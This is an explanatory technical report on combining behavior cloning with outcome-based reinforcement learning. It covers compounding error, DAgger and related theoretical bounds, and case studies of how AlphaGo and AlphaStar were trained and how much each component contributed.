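# Imitation Followed by Reinforcement Learning on Outcomes in Game-Playing and Robot Agents

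## Why a copied policy drifts and what outcome feedback can correct

Many game-playing programs and robot controllers learn in two stages. A neural network first trains on recordings of people doing the task until it predicts fairly well what a person would do next. It then does the task itself, often many thousands of times, while reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to success more likely. DeepMind built AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, roughly this way. Robotics groups now do the same with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions.

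Imitation learns from recordings of what a person did, and reinforcement learning then uses whether each attempt worked. Judging what this outcome feedback adds requires knowing what copying alone gets wrong. Small errors compound only under certain conditions, although this is the usual explanation for why copying fails.

### Copying recorded actions

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here it is a neural network, usually written $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action and $\theta$ is the network's weights. A demonstration is a recorded run of the task by a human or another competent controller. A rollout is one attempt by the policy from start to finish.

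Behavior cloning trains the policy by supervised learning to predict the action the demonstrator took. Over a set $D$ of recorded situations and actions, it minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

For each recorded situation, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the demonstrator's actual choice. The loss is 0 when that probability is 100%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%, so it is largest for human actions to which the network gave a low probability. The resulting policy, before any reinforcement learning, is called a clone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that language models learn to predict text with the same loss.

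Cloning needs no trial and error and no definition of success, which makes it useful for skills that are easy to show but hard to specify. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. It also notes that a low loss on the recordings does not guarantee success when the policy runs. Success also depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the policy will encounter.

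### How small errors grow

A clone trains only on situations that the demonstrator reached, but when it runs by itself, its own earlier actions determine what comes next. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists the ordinary reasons its path will differ from the demonstrator's: the network may be too small to reproduce the demonstrator's decisions, and a finite set of demonstrations leaves out part of the task. In a process called compounding error, a mistake then takes the clone into unfamiliar situations, where its predictions are worse and more mistakes follow.

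Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose the task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the demonstrator's situations. The expected total cost $C$ of the clone $\hat\pi$ then exceeds that of the demonstrator $\pi^*$ by at most a term that grows with the square of the task length:

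$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the clone has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and the other because a mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps.

Take a task of 100 steps and a 1% chance of error at each. The clone gets through without any error in about 37% of rollouts. If it never recovers, every step from the first error onward is lost, and the average loss is

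$$100 - \sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.99^t \approx 37 \text{ steps}.$$

At this error rate, the formula's upper limit on the loss is 100 steps, which is the whole task, so the limit is uninformative. The quadratic growth is easier to see with rarer errors. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a clone that never recovers loses about 5 steps in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

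Now suppose the clone can recover, meaning that it gets back to a path that leads to success, and that it loses five steps with each error. At an error rate of 1% per step, it makes one error per 100 steps on average and loses about 5 steps. Over 200 steps it loses about 10. Most of the difference between losing 37 steps and losing 5 comes from what happens after an error, and demonstrations by a competent person contain few examples of that.

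### DAgger: the demonstrator labels the clone's own situations

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. An ordinary clone runs first, and the demonstrator gives the correct action for each situation the clone reached. A new policy then trains on these labels together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the demonstrator can also take some of the actions, so that the data do not fill up with situations reached through a very poor policy's mistakes. On-policy data is experience gathered by the policy being trained, including the situations its mistakes lead to.

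If a policy disagrees with the demonstrator at a rate $\epsilon$ in its own situations, then

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

$u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. In the worked example it is 5. When $u$ stays small, the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. When a mistake can't be undone, as when a robot drops a glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost can again grow with the square. $\epsilon$ also has a different meaning here. Cloning reduces the error rate in the demonstrator's situations, but its loss does not control the rate elsewhere.

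Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human driver as the demonstrator. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Under plain cloning, more laps from the human did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and contained almost no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the policy never fell off.

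In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the clone had no examples of standing right up against one and often got stuck there. DAgger collected examples of those situations, and its best policy covered about 3,030 units of distance per stage, out of an average stage length of 4,200 to 4,300.

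This approach requires a demonstrator who is available to label whatever situation the policy gets into, which Foster and colleagues note can be costly or infeasible.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

Ross and colleagues write that the $T^2\epsilon$ bound is tight, meaning that there are tasks where the loss really does grow that way. For years this was the standard case against plain cloning. Foster and colleagues showed that it holds the wrong thing fixed. They consider a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same situation and a clone trained on $n$ demonstrations with the log-likelihood loss above. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the clone's expected reward $J$ falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

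$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest total reward a rollout can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The task length $T$ does not appear.

The proof uses the chance that the clone and demonstrator disagree at any point in a rollout. This chance is the same whichever of them is acting, because they face the same situations until they first disagree. The clone can lose at most $R$ times this chance, which falls with more demonstrations. In the worked example, a 1% error rate per step gives a 63% chance of at least one error over 100 steps. In the older argument, the rate stays at 1% as the task gets longer. But with enough demonstrations of the longer task, the rate can fall, so the chance of an error somewhere in the rollout need not rise.

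The result has three conditions. First, the total reward must not grow with length, which holds for a game that gives a reward of 1 for a win however many moves it took. If each step gives its own reward, the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$. Second, the policy must use the same weights at every step, as almost all neural policies do. Third, the learner's network must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, no method that queries the demonstrator during training, including DAgger, can beat plain cloning on every problem.

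Their experiments mostly support this. Clones of a simulated walking figure and of an Atari player did not fall further behind their demonstrators as the task got longer. In a bracket-matching task the clones did fall further behind, apparently because longer strings need a more complex network. But the demonstrators in these tests were neural networks with the same architecture as their clones, so each clone was capable of representing the policy it copied, which isn't guaranteed when the demonstrator is human.

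In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) examined recordings of people remotely controlling a robot to open a drawer. The operators paused for several steps at the handle, perhaps to make sure of the grip, while the camera image stayed nearly the same. A policy that receives only the current image has no record of how long the pause has lasted. It learns to assign some probability to waiting and some to pulling, which takes it off the demonstrated path in rollouts.

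In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied why clones do better when they commit to several actions before looking again. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, they compared the effect of compounding error with the effect of a demonstrator using memory that the clone lacks. Replacing the demonstrator with one that used no memory changed the benefit of committing to several actions far more than measures against compounding error did. So some failures that look like drift come from missing memory, and a longer history of images can fix those without outcome feedback.

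*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows theoretically that when a network cannot represent its demonstrator, the unavoidable part of the error can again grow in proportion to length, and efficient algorithms are unlikely to do substantially better in the worst case. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested this on language models solving arithmetic and mathematics problems. Plain cloning matched the expert when the expert was a further-trained version of the student's own base model, and training on the student's own answers added nothing. Cloning fell well short when the examples came from outside the model's family. They also proved that cloning's disadvantage can appear in a single-step task, where errors cannot compound.

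### Why continuous actions can make it worse

A clone can match a demonstrator's Go move exactly, but it will almost never output exactly the same real-valued command for a robot arm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the earlier arguments, which count exact matches, therefore fail for such commands. A clone's average distance from the demonstrator's command can be close to zero even if the two differ at every step.

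Error can still grow faster than quadratically with the number of steps, $T$. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which the demonstrator is smooth and predictable and the physical system is stable, so the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly. Even so, for any smooth clone that reacts only to the current state, the family includes a task where the clone's error in operation is at least about $1.05^T$ times the error achievable in the demonstrator's situations, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

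The argument uses two systems that cannot be distinguished from the demonstrations alone. Each has a demonstrator that keeps it stable, but the actions that stabilize one system destabilize the other. Sending no commands would be safe in both systems but would imitate the demonstrator poorly. Any policy that imitates well therefore risks destabilizing the system it actually controls. In a simulation of these systems, sending no commands or random commands ended up better than every learned policy.

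These are worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid them. One is to collect demonstrations that also cover states near the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) does this by adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the data contain small corrections. In that analysis, the learner does not need to query the demonstrator repeatedly, as it does in DAgger.

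Another is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries out several before using a new observation. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, Lazzati and colleagues measured 68.9% success for clones that predicted one action at a time and 89.2% for clones that used chunks. Clones that chose each action from an image several steps old reached 94.0%. They attribute this partly to the older image coming from a point where less error has built up.

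A weak clone is therefore a poor baseline. If reinforcement learning raises a single-action clone from 69% to 89%, a better cloning method would have achieved the same gain.

### Turning results into updates

An outcome reward $R$ is a score for the result of a whole attempt, typically 1 for a win or a completed task and 0 otherwise. RL fine-tuning is reinforcement learning that starts from the clone's weights or builds on its actions, and its aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R]$. The simplest method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. After each rollout it changes the weights by

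$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The gradient term is the direction in which the weights must move to make action $a_t$ more probable in situation $s_t$. Cloning follows the same gradient, with a weight of 1 on every human action. REINFORCE applies it to the policy's own actions and weights them by the result. With a reward of 1 or 0, the network trains on its successful rollouts as if they were demonstrations and ignores the rest.

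This is a blunt instrument, because every action in a won game gets the same credit, blunders included. Only over many rollouts do the good actions stand out. A value function speeds this up. It is a learned prediction of the outcome from a given situation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t=s,\, a_t=a].$$

In a game with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $V$ is the probability of winning from the current state, and $Q$ is that probability after a particular move. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better an action turns out than the value function predicted. A simple estimate from one rollout is $R - V(s_t)$. If the prediction was 0.8, a win gives $+0.2$ and a loss gives $-0.8$, so an unexpected loss changes the weights much more than an expected win.

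Replacing $R$ with this estimate removes much of the update's noise without changing its average direction. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) describes a widely used refinement that blends actual rewards with the value function's later predictions, which reduces noise but introduces some bias.

Nothing so far stops the policy from wandering away from sensible human behavior if that happens to pay. Many systems therefore add a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, often the clone:

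$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s)}\right].$$

The sum in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the policy comes to choose evenly between two actions. The divergence is about 0.5 if the clone gave one of them a probability of 10%, and about 2.8 if the clone gave it 0.1%. The penalty is therefore mild for shifts among actions people take and steep for shifts toward actions they almost never take. This protects against nonsensical actions but also discourages strategies that no human has tried.

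### Changing the situations and changing the target

RL fine-tuning differs from cloning in two ways that are easy to run together. It trains on the situations that the policy itself reaches, and it replaces the target "match the human" with "succeed". An identity that Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, use as their starting point has a place for each. Written with advantages, it gives the exact difference in expected reward between a policy $\pi$ and the demonstrator $\pi^*$:

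$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t,a_t\sim\pi}\!\left[A^{\pi^*}(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The average is over situations that $\pi$ reaches, whereas cloning measures error in situations that the demonstrator reaches. Each action is weighted by its advantage, which is what it would gain or lose if the demonstrator took over afterwards. The cloning loss does not distinguish harmless disagreements, which count zero here, from fatal ones, which count heavily. For example, a policy trained to succeed does not need to reproduce the operator's pause, as long as the drawer opens.

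The identity also shows that a policy cannot outperform the demonstrator by matching it exactly, because the right-hand side is then zero. To do better, the policy must in some states choose actions with a positive advantage over the demonstrator's, but a loss that rewards agreement discourages those actions.

| Method | Situations in training | Target | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | The demonstrator's | Match the demonstrator | A label for every step |
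| DAgger | The policy's own | Match the demonstrator | A label for every step |
| Advantage-weighted cloning | The demonstrator's | Succeed | A weight for every recorded step |
| RL fine-tuning | The policy's own | Succeed | Usually one score per rollout |

DAgger changes only the situations the policy trains on, so it can teach the policy to recover only as the demonstrator would. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observe that imitation methods of this type neither need nor benefit from information about how good or bad an action's consequences are.

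Another approach changes only the training target. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a cloning loss that multiplies each recorded action's log-likelihood by its advantage, so that the policy copies the better decisions more strongly than the worse ones. This removes some of the demonstrator's mistakes, but the policy still never trains on its own mistakes. Reweighting the recordings therefore does not avoid the drift described by the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, which covers every method that learns from recordings alone, including those that know the reward, as long as the policy is smooth and reacts only to the current state.

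When a fine-tuned policy outperforms the cloned policy it started from, the improvement could come from training in the situations it reaches itself, from training on outcomes instead of the demonstrator's actions, or from both. A robot that stops dropping things may have needed only practice in its own situations, which DAgger might also have provided. Performance well above the demonstrator's is better evidence that training on outcomes mattered.

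Outcome feedback also gives the learner little information. A win after 200 moves yields a single bit, which the learner must use to judge all 200. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes reinforcement learning as on-policy with a sparse reward and supervised fine-tuning as off-policy with a dense one. It explores a method for language models, inspired in part by DAgger, that trains on the model's own outputs with a dense signal.

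The outcome reward comes from outside the demonstrations. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that sampling from one's own policy creates no new information. In the language-model training they study, the reward comes from a model fitted to preference data that was already available. By contrast, scoring a Go game by its rules or checking whether a drawer is open adds a fact about each rollout that the demonstrations did not contain.

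But the policy has to succeed sometimes. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a policy that always fails gets a REINFORCE update of exactly zero, however many rollouts it makes. A clone that succeeds one time in twenty produces some rewarded rollouts to learn from, which is a large part of why imitation comes first.

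## AlphaGo: from predicting human moves to winning games

AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-size Go without a handicap. DeepMind published the method in January 2016. It makes a good first example because copying human moves, learning from results and searching during play were separate parts, which the team could switch off one at a time. As of 2026, strong Go programs such as the open-source KataGo no longer start from human games and instead learn by playing against themselves.

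In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. A program has to narrow down the moves it considers and judge positions long before the game ends. AlphaGo used a policy network to select moves and a value network, a neural network that serves as the value function, to judge positions.

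### Three weeks of human moves

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, started with 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go Server. The players ranked from 6 to 9 dan, the top of the server's scale. The team set aside a million positions for testing and trained a 13-layer network on the rest with the cloning loss, showing it each position in all eight rotations and reflections. The input included the stones and some simple facts about the board, such as how many stones a move would capture. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

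The best clone predicted the human's move in 57.0% of the test positions. The previous record, from another research group, was 44.4%.

AlphaGo played its matches with a smaller, faster network than that clone. The clone averaged its predictions over all eight orientations of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The match network took 4.8 milliseconds and predicted 55.4% of human moves correctly. When the two networks played each other without search, the clone won 69% of games. When each guided AlphaGo's search, the clone won only 5%, because AlphaGo could examine far fewer positions in the same time with the slower network.

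Accuracy also poorly predicted how much stronger one network was than another. Without the averaging, enlarging the match network raised its accuracy by only half a percentage point, to 55.9%, yet the larger network beat the smaller one in 67% of games played without search. Accuracy, like the cloning loss, counts every disagreement with the human equally.

### One day of self-play

The team then copied the clone's weights into a second network and trained it by self-play against current or earlier versions of itself. The reward was $z=+1$ for a win and $z=-1$ for a loss, with no reward before the end of the game. The team updated the weights with REINFORCE after each batch of 128 games. In the first run, the update used $z$ alone, so a loss made the moves that led to it less probable. If the reward for a loss had been 0, losses would have had no effect. Once the team had a value network,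 it repeated the training and subtracted that network's prediction from each result, which improved play slightly.

The opponent in each batch was a randomly chosen earlier version of the network. The team added the current version to the pool of opponents every 500 batches, so that the policy would not learn tricks that worked only against its latest version. Silver, who led the project, said in a 2017 Q&A that such updates can make a network lose earlier improvements. The update had no KL penalty, so only the starting weights tied the policy to human play.

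The whole run took one day on 50 GPUs and consisted of 10,000 batches, or 1.28 million games. Each game supplied one result to learn from, compared with the 28.4 million labeled moves that trained the clone.

Playing without search, the RL policy won more than 80% of its games against the clone and 85% against Pachi. Pachi was then the strongest open-source Go program and simulated 100,000 continuations before each move. An earlier supervised network had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

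The jump from 11% to 85% looks like the effect of reinforcement learning, but much of it is not. In a separate tournament that Silver and colleagues ran, AlphaGo's own clone beat Pachi in 55% of games before any reinforcement learning. Elo ratings make these figures easier to compare. An Elo rating is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected win rate:

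$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(e_B-e_A)/400}}.$$

A player who wins 11% of games against Pachi is about 360 Elo points weaker than Pachi, one who wins 55% is about 35 points stronger, and one who wins 85% is about 300 points stronger. Of the total gain of roughly 660 points, about 400 came from better cloning and about 265 from reinforcement learning. Even this may overstate the contribution of reinforcement learning, since Pachi ran 400,000 simulations per move against the clone and only 100,000 against the RL policy.

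The direct match gives a similar estimate, because winning 80% of games corresponds to a lead of about 240 points. On its own, it would be weaker evidence, because the clone was the RL policy's first training opponent and some of the lead could have come from learning to beat it in particular. Pachi was not in the training pool and worked quite differently, so the gain against Pachi makes a general improvement more likely.

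### Learning who is winning

The value network had to predict a game's final result from a single position. When the team trained it on the human games, it memorized them. The data set held 29.4 million positions but only 160,000 results, because the roughly 184 positions in each game all shared the same result. Each position also differed from the last by only one stone. The network's mean squared error, the average of $(z-v(s))^2$ where $z$ is the result and $v(s)$ is the network's prediction, was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on the test positions.

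The team's solution was to generate more than 30 million new games and take just one position from each. A computer produced each game as follows:

1. It picked a random move number $U$ between 1 and 450.
2. The clone played both sides up to move $U-1$.
3. Move $U$ was a random legal move.
4. The RL policy played both sides from there to the end.

From each game, the network trained only on the position right after the random move, labeled with the game's result. The clone's opening and the random move made these positions more varied. The RL policy played every move after that, so the label was a fair sample of how the RL policy would do from that position. After a week of training on 50 GPUs, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on the test positions. These test positions came from self-play and the earlier ones from human games, so the two test errors are not directly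 comparable. But the gap between training and test error had almost closed, which is evidence that the network was no longer memorizing.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later avoided the overfitting while still training on human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, they trained one network to predict both the human's move and the winner from the same KGS games, and gave the winner's part of the loss a weight of only 0.01.

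The value network's main advantage was speed. Go programs usually judged a position by playing it out to the end many times with a fast, crude policy and counting the wins. Go programmers call these simulated games rollouts, but this report calls them playouts to distinguish them from a policy's full attempts at a task. On positions from human games, the value network predicted the winner more accurately than 100 playouts with AlphaGo's fast policy. It was nearly as accurate as 100 playouts with the RL policy and used 15,000 times less computation.

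### Why the clone guided the search

AlphaGo chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree, at each step taking the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average evaluation, on a scale from $-1$ to $+1$, across earlier simulations that included the move, and $N$ is the number of those simulations. $P$ is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move. The constant $c$ was 5. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high probability under the policy network but have appeared in few simulations.

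At the end of the branch, AlphaGo evaluated the new position by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of one playout. The playout policy was also trained to imitate human moves. It predicted only 24.2% of them correctly, but it took two microseconds per move. AlphaGo then used the evaluation to update the averages for every move along the branch. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

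AlphaGo performed better when $P$ came from the clone than when it came from the RL policy, even though the RL policy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one.

The bonus formula shows why variety could matter so much. For a move the search has not tried, the bonus is $5P$ times the square root of the number of visits to the position. If the policy gives the move a probability of 1%, the bonus reaches 0.5 after 100 visits, but at 0.1% it takes 10,000. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one move can play well by itself, but when that move is wrong, the search is slow to try other moves.

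This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it. A simple test could have spread out the RL policy's probabilities and checked whether it then guided the search as well as the clone. The 2026 textbook *Learning to Play* still describes the result as surprising and says that more work is needed to understand it.

The value network, however, made the program stronger when it was trained on the RL policy's games than when it was trained on the clone's. So in the program that played Fan Hui, the European champion, the RL policy never proposed a move and influenced play only through the value network.

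### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing parts and running a tournament between the resulting versions, with five seconds per move on a single machine. When they removed the network trained to imitate human moves, the search took its move probabilities from a simpler policy based on local stone patterns.

| Move probabilities | Evaluation of positions | Elo rating |
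|---|---|---|
| Clone, no search | None | 1,517 |
| Pattern policy | Playouts | 1,457 |
| Pattern policy | Value network | 1,655 |
| Pattern policy | Value network and playouts | 2,077 |
| Clone | Value network | 2,177 |
| Clone | Playouts | 2,416 |
| Clone | Value network and playouts | 2,890 |

The clone alone rated above Pachi (1,298) but well below Crazy Stone (1,929), the best commercial program. Adding search with playouts raised its rating by 899 points to 2,416. This version was far stronger than any earlier program, though everything it had learned came from imitating human moves. During play, it used the simulated win or loss at the end of each playout, but none of its networks had learned from results beforehand.

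Adding the value network gained another 474 points, and the full program won 95% of its games against the version without it. The 474-point gain is the best available figure for what learning from outcomes added to the finished program, and it is about half of what search added to the clone.

These shares depend on the order in which the parts are added. If the value network is added first, searching with it raises the clone's rating from 1,517 to 2,177, and playouts then add 713 points. Replacing the clone with the pattern policy in the full program lowers the rating by 813 points. The parts did different jobs, and each contributed more alongside the others, so there is no single correct way to divide among them the 1,373-point gap between the clone and the full program.

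The ratings are also only approximate summaries of the games. The clone with playouts rates 239 points above the clone with the value network, so it should win about 80% of the games between them, but it won 61%.

The 474 points also cannot all be credited to the day of self-play, because a value network trained on the clone's games would have learned from wins and losses too, without an RL policy. The team found this version weaker but did not report by how much. The tournament did not include the RL policy, so the policy's lead of about 240 points over the clone comes only from their direct match. The experiments therefore show that a value function learned from game results helped a great deal, but not how much of that help required RL fine-tuning of the policy.

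More computation had a similarly large effect. With the same trained networks, going from one search thread to 40 raised the rating from 2,203 to 2,890. Spreading the search over many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, raised it to 3,140.

### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

The distributed version of AlphaGo played Fan Hui in October 2015 and won the formal match 5–0. It also won three of five informal games with less time per player.

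The version of AlphaGo that faced Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016 differed in several ways from the one that had beaten Fan Hui. According to a later paper by Silver and colleagues, its value network learned from fast games played by the full program, including search, instead of games played by the policy network alone. The team repeated this step several times, so each new value network learned from a stronger player. The networks were also larger, trained for longer, and ran on Google's specialized chips. In a later tournament, this version was rated 3,739 and the earlier one 3,144. Because all of these changes were made together, it is impossible to tell from the 595-point gain how much the better outcome data contributed.

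AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Professional commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, cites the move as an example of going beyond imitation to find new strategies.

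A policy that only copied people would almost never have chosen the move, so the search and the evaluations must have outweighed the human prior. The move is therefore good evidence that the complete program could depart from human habits, but weaker evidence about the effect of training on outcomes, because the search could also have found it through playouts. People can also find moves with an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000. Google gave the same estimate for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only loss.

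AlphaGo was in a strong position in that game until it answered Lee's move with a mistake on move 79. According to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was still about 70% after that mistake. The estimate collapsed only at move 87, and AlphaGo later resigned. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional player, reviewed the game and concluded that Lee's move should not have worked, which would mean that AlphaGo missed a winning reply.

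Hsu (2020), summarizing remarks by Silver, writes that such holes appeared in roughly one game in five, and that Silver had predicted before the match that AlphaGo might lose a game this way. *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* quotes Silver's remedy, "more iterations of reinforcement learning", which would let the system find and correct its own errors.

### Recovery was not measured

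The RL policy might have beaten the clone because it made fewer mistakes, recovered better after them, or had better plans from the start. The published win rates don't separate these effects, and no experiment in the 2016 paper isolated recovery from bad positions. An experiment could have started the clone and the RL policy from the same slightly losing positions, against the same opponent, and compared how often each won.

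Self-play gave the policy a chance to learn to recover from its own mistakes, since it trained on the positions that followed them. The value network also trained on positions that followed errors, because every position in its training data came right after a random move, and random moves in Go are usually bad. But the team reported the network's accuracy by stage of the game, not separately for positions that followed a blunder.

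There was also no comparison with DAgger, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain of roughly 240 to 265 points from self-play came from practice in positions the policy itself reached and how much came from changing the goal to winning.

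## AlphaStar: staying close to human play while learning to win

AlphaStar is a DeepMind agent that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Unlike AlphaGo, it does not search during play, so every action comes directly from a network trained first by cloning and then by reinforcement learning. DeepMind added the uses of human data one at a time and measured the agent's strength after each addition. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning appeared only when a penalty kept the policy close to human play.

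In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, put up buildings, train armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. Games last about ten minutes. Both players act at the same time, and each sees the enemy only near their own units.

### Strategies that pay off only when complete

An agent's action in StarCraft II specifies what to do, which units do it, where, and when the agent will next observe the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible actions at about $10^{26}$ per step. A game takes thousands of actions, and the win or loss comes only at the end. In *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that opened the game to researchers, standard reinforcement learning agents could not learn to beat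 even the easiest built-in opponent in the full game.

Go also has far too many continuations to check, yet programs now learn it without human games, so large numbers alone do not explain this. StarCraft has the further difficulty that many strategies work only when a player carries them out completely. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that fights well with ground units. To switch to aircraft, it must construct different buildings, train the aircraft and learn to fly them. While it still flies them badly, it loses more often than before, so reinforcement learning makes the switch less likely before the policy can learn to use aircraft well.

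Suppose a plan needs ten particular decisions and a clone makes each of them with 80% probability. It completes the plan in about 11% of games. If early losses push each probability down to 40%, it completes the plan in about one game in 10,000, which leaves almost no wins to learn from.

### A clone that follows a chosen strategy

DeepMind trained one clone per race on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The team summarized the player's strategy in each recording as $z$, which lists the first 20 buildings and units in order, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. The network learned to predict the player's next action from $z$ and everything the player had observed so far. Including $z$ let the network learn that the same position calls for different actions under different strategies. The team left $z$ blank in 10% of the training, which taught the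 network to play without being given a strategy.

The team then trained the clones further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200 on the game's matchmaking scale. In games between two Protoss players, this raised the win rate against the "elite" built-in opponent from 87% to 96%.

Against people, the clones had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players. That is strong for pure imitation, but about 2,500 points below the players whose winning games they had imitated. Under the game's rating model, a player rated that far below an opponent would almost never win.

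### Learning from one result per game

In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward was $+1$ for a win, 0 for a draw and $-1$ for a loss. Two techniques made it easier to learn from so little information. The first gave the value function the opponent's observations during training. The value function isn't used when the policy plays, so this gives the agent no unfair advantage. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of games on average, compared with 22% for agents whose value function received only their own observations.

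The second was a rule for deciding how much of the result to credit to each action. It replaces the final result with

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_t + G_{t+1} & \text{if } Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) \ge V(s_{t+1}),\\ r_t + V(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. As long as the later actions turn out at least as well as the value function predicted, the update uses what actually happened. At the first action that turns out worse, it uses the prediction instead. A good opening therefore takes no blame for a blunder eight minutes later. Adding this rule raised the average win rate in the same test from 73% to 82%.

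### The KL penalty as a means of exploration

A KL penalty discourages actions that humans rarely take, and in AlphaStar it also helped exploration. Without it, the policy tends to settle on whichever strategy is easiest to improve and stop trying the others. The penalty pulled the action probabilities back towards the clone's, so the policy kept trying many human strategies while it learned to execute them better. In the ten-decision example, cutting a probability from 80% to 40% adds about 0.38 units of divergence at every decision, so training favors the change only if it wins enough games.

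The main agents also earned extra rewards for following a human strategy. In some games, the agent received a $z$ from a random human recording at the start, and it earned more the closer its build order and units came to that summary. Each of these pseudo-rewards was active with a probability of 25%. In other games, the agent received no $z$ and chose its own strategy, as it did in all rated games against people.

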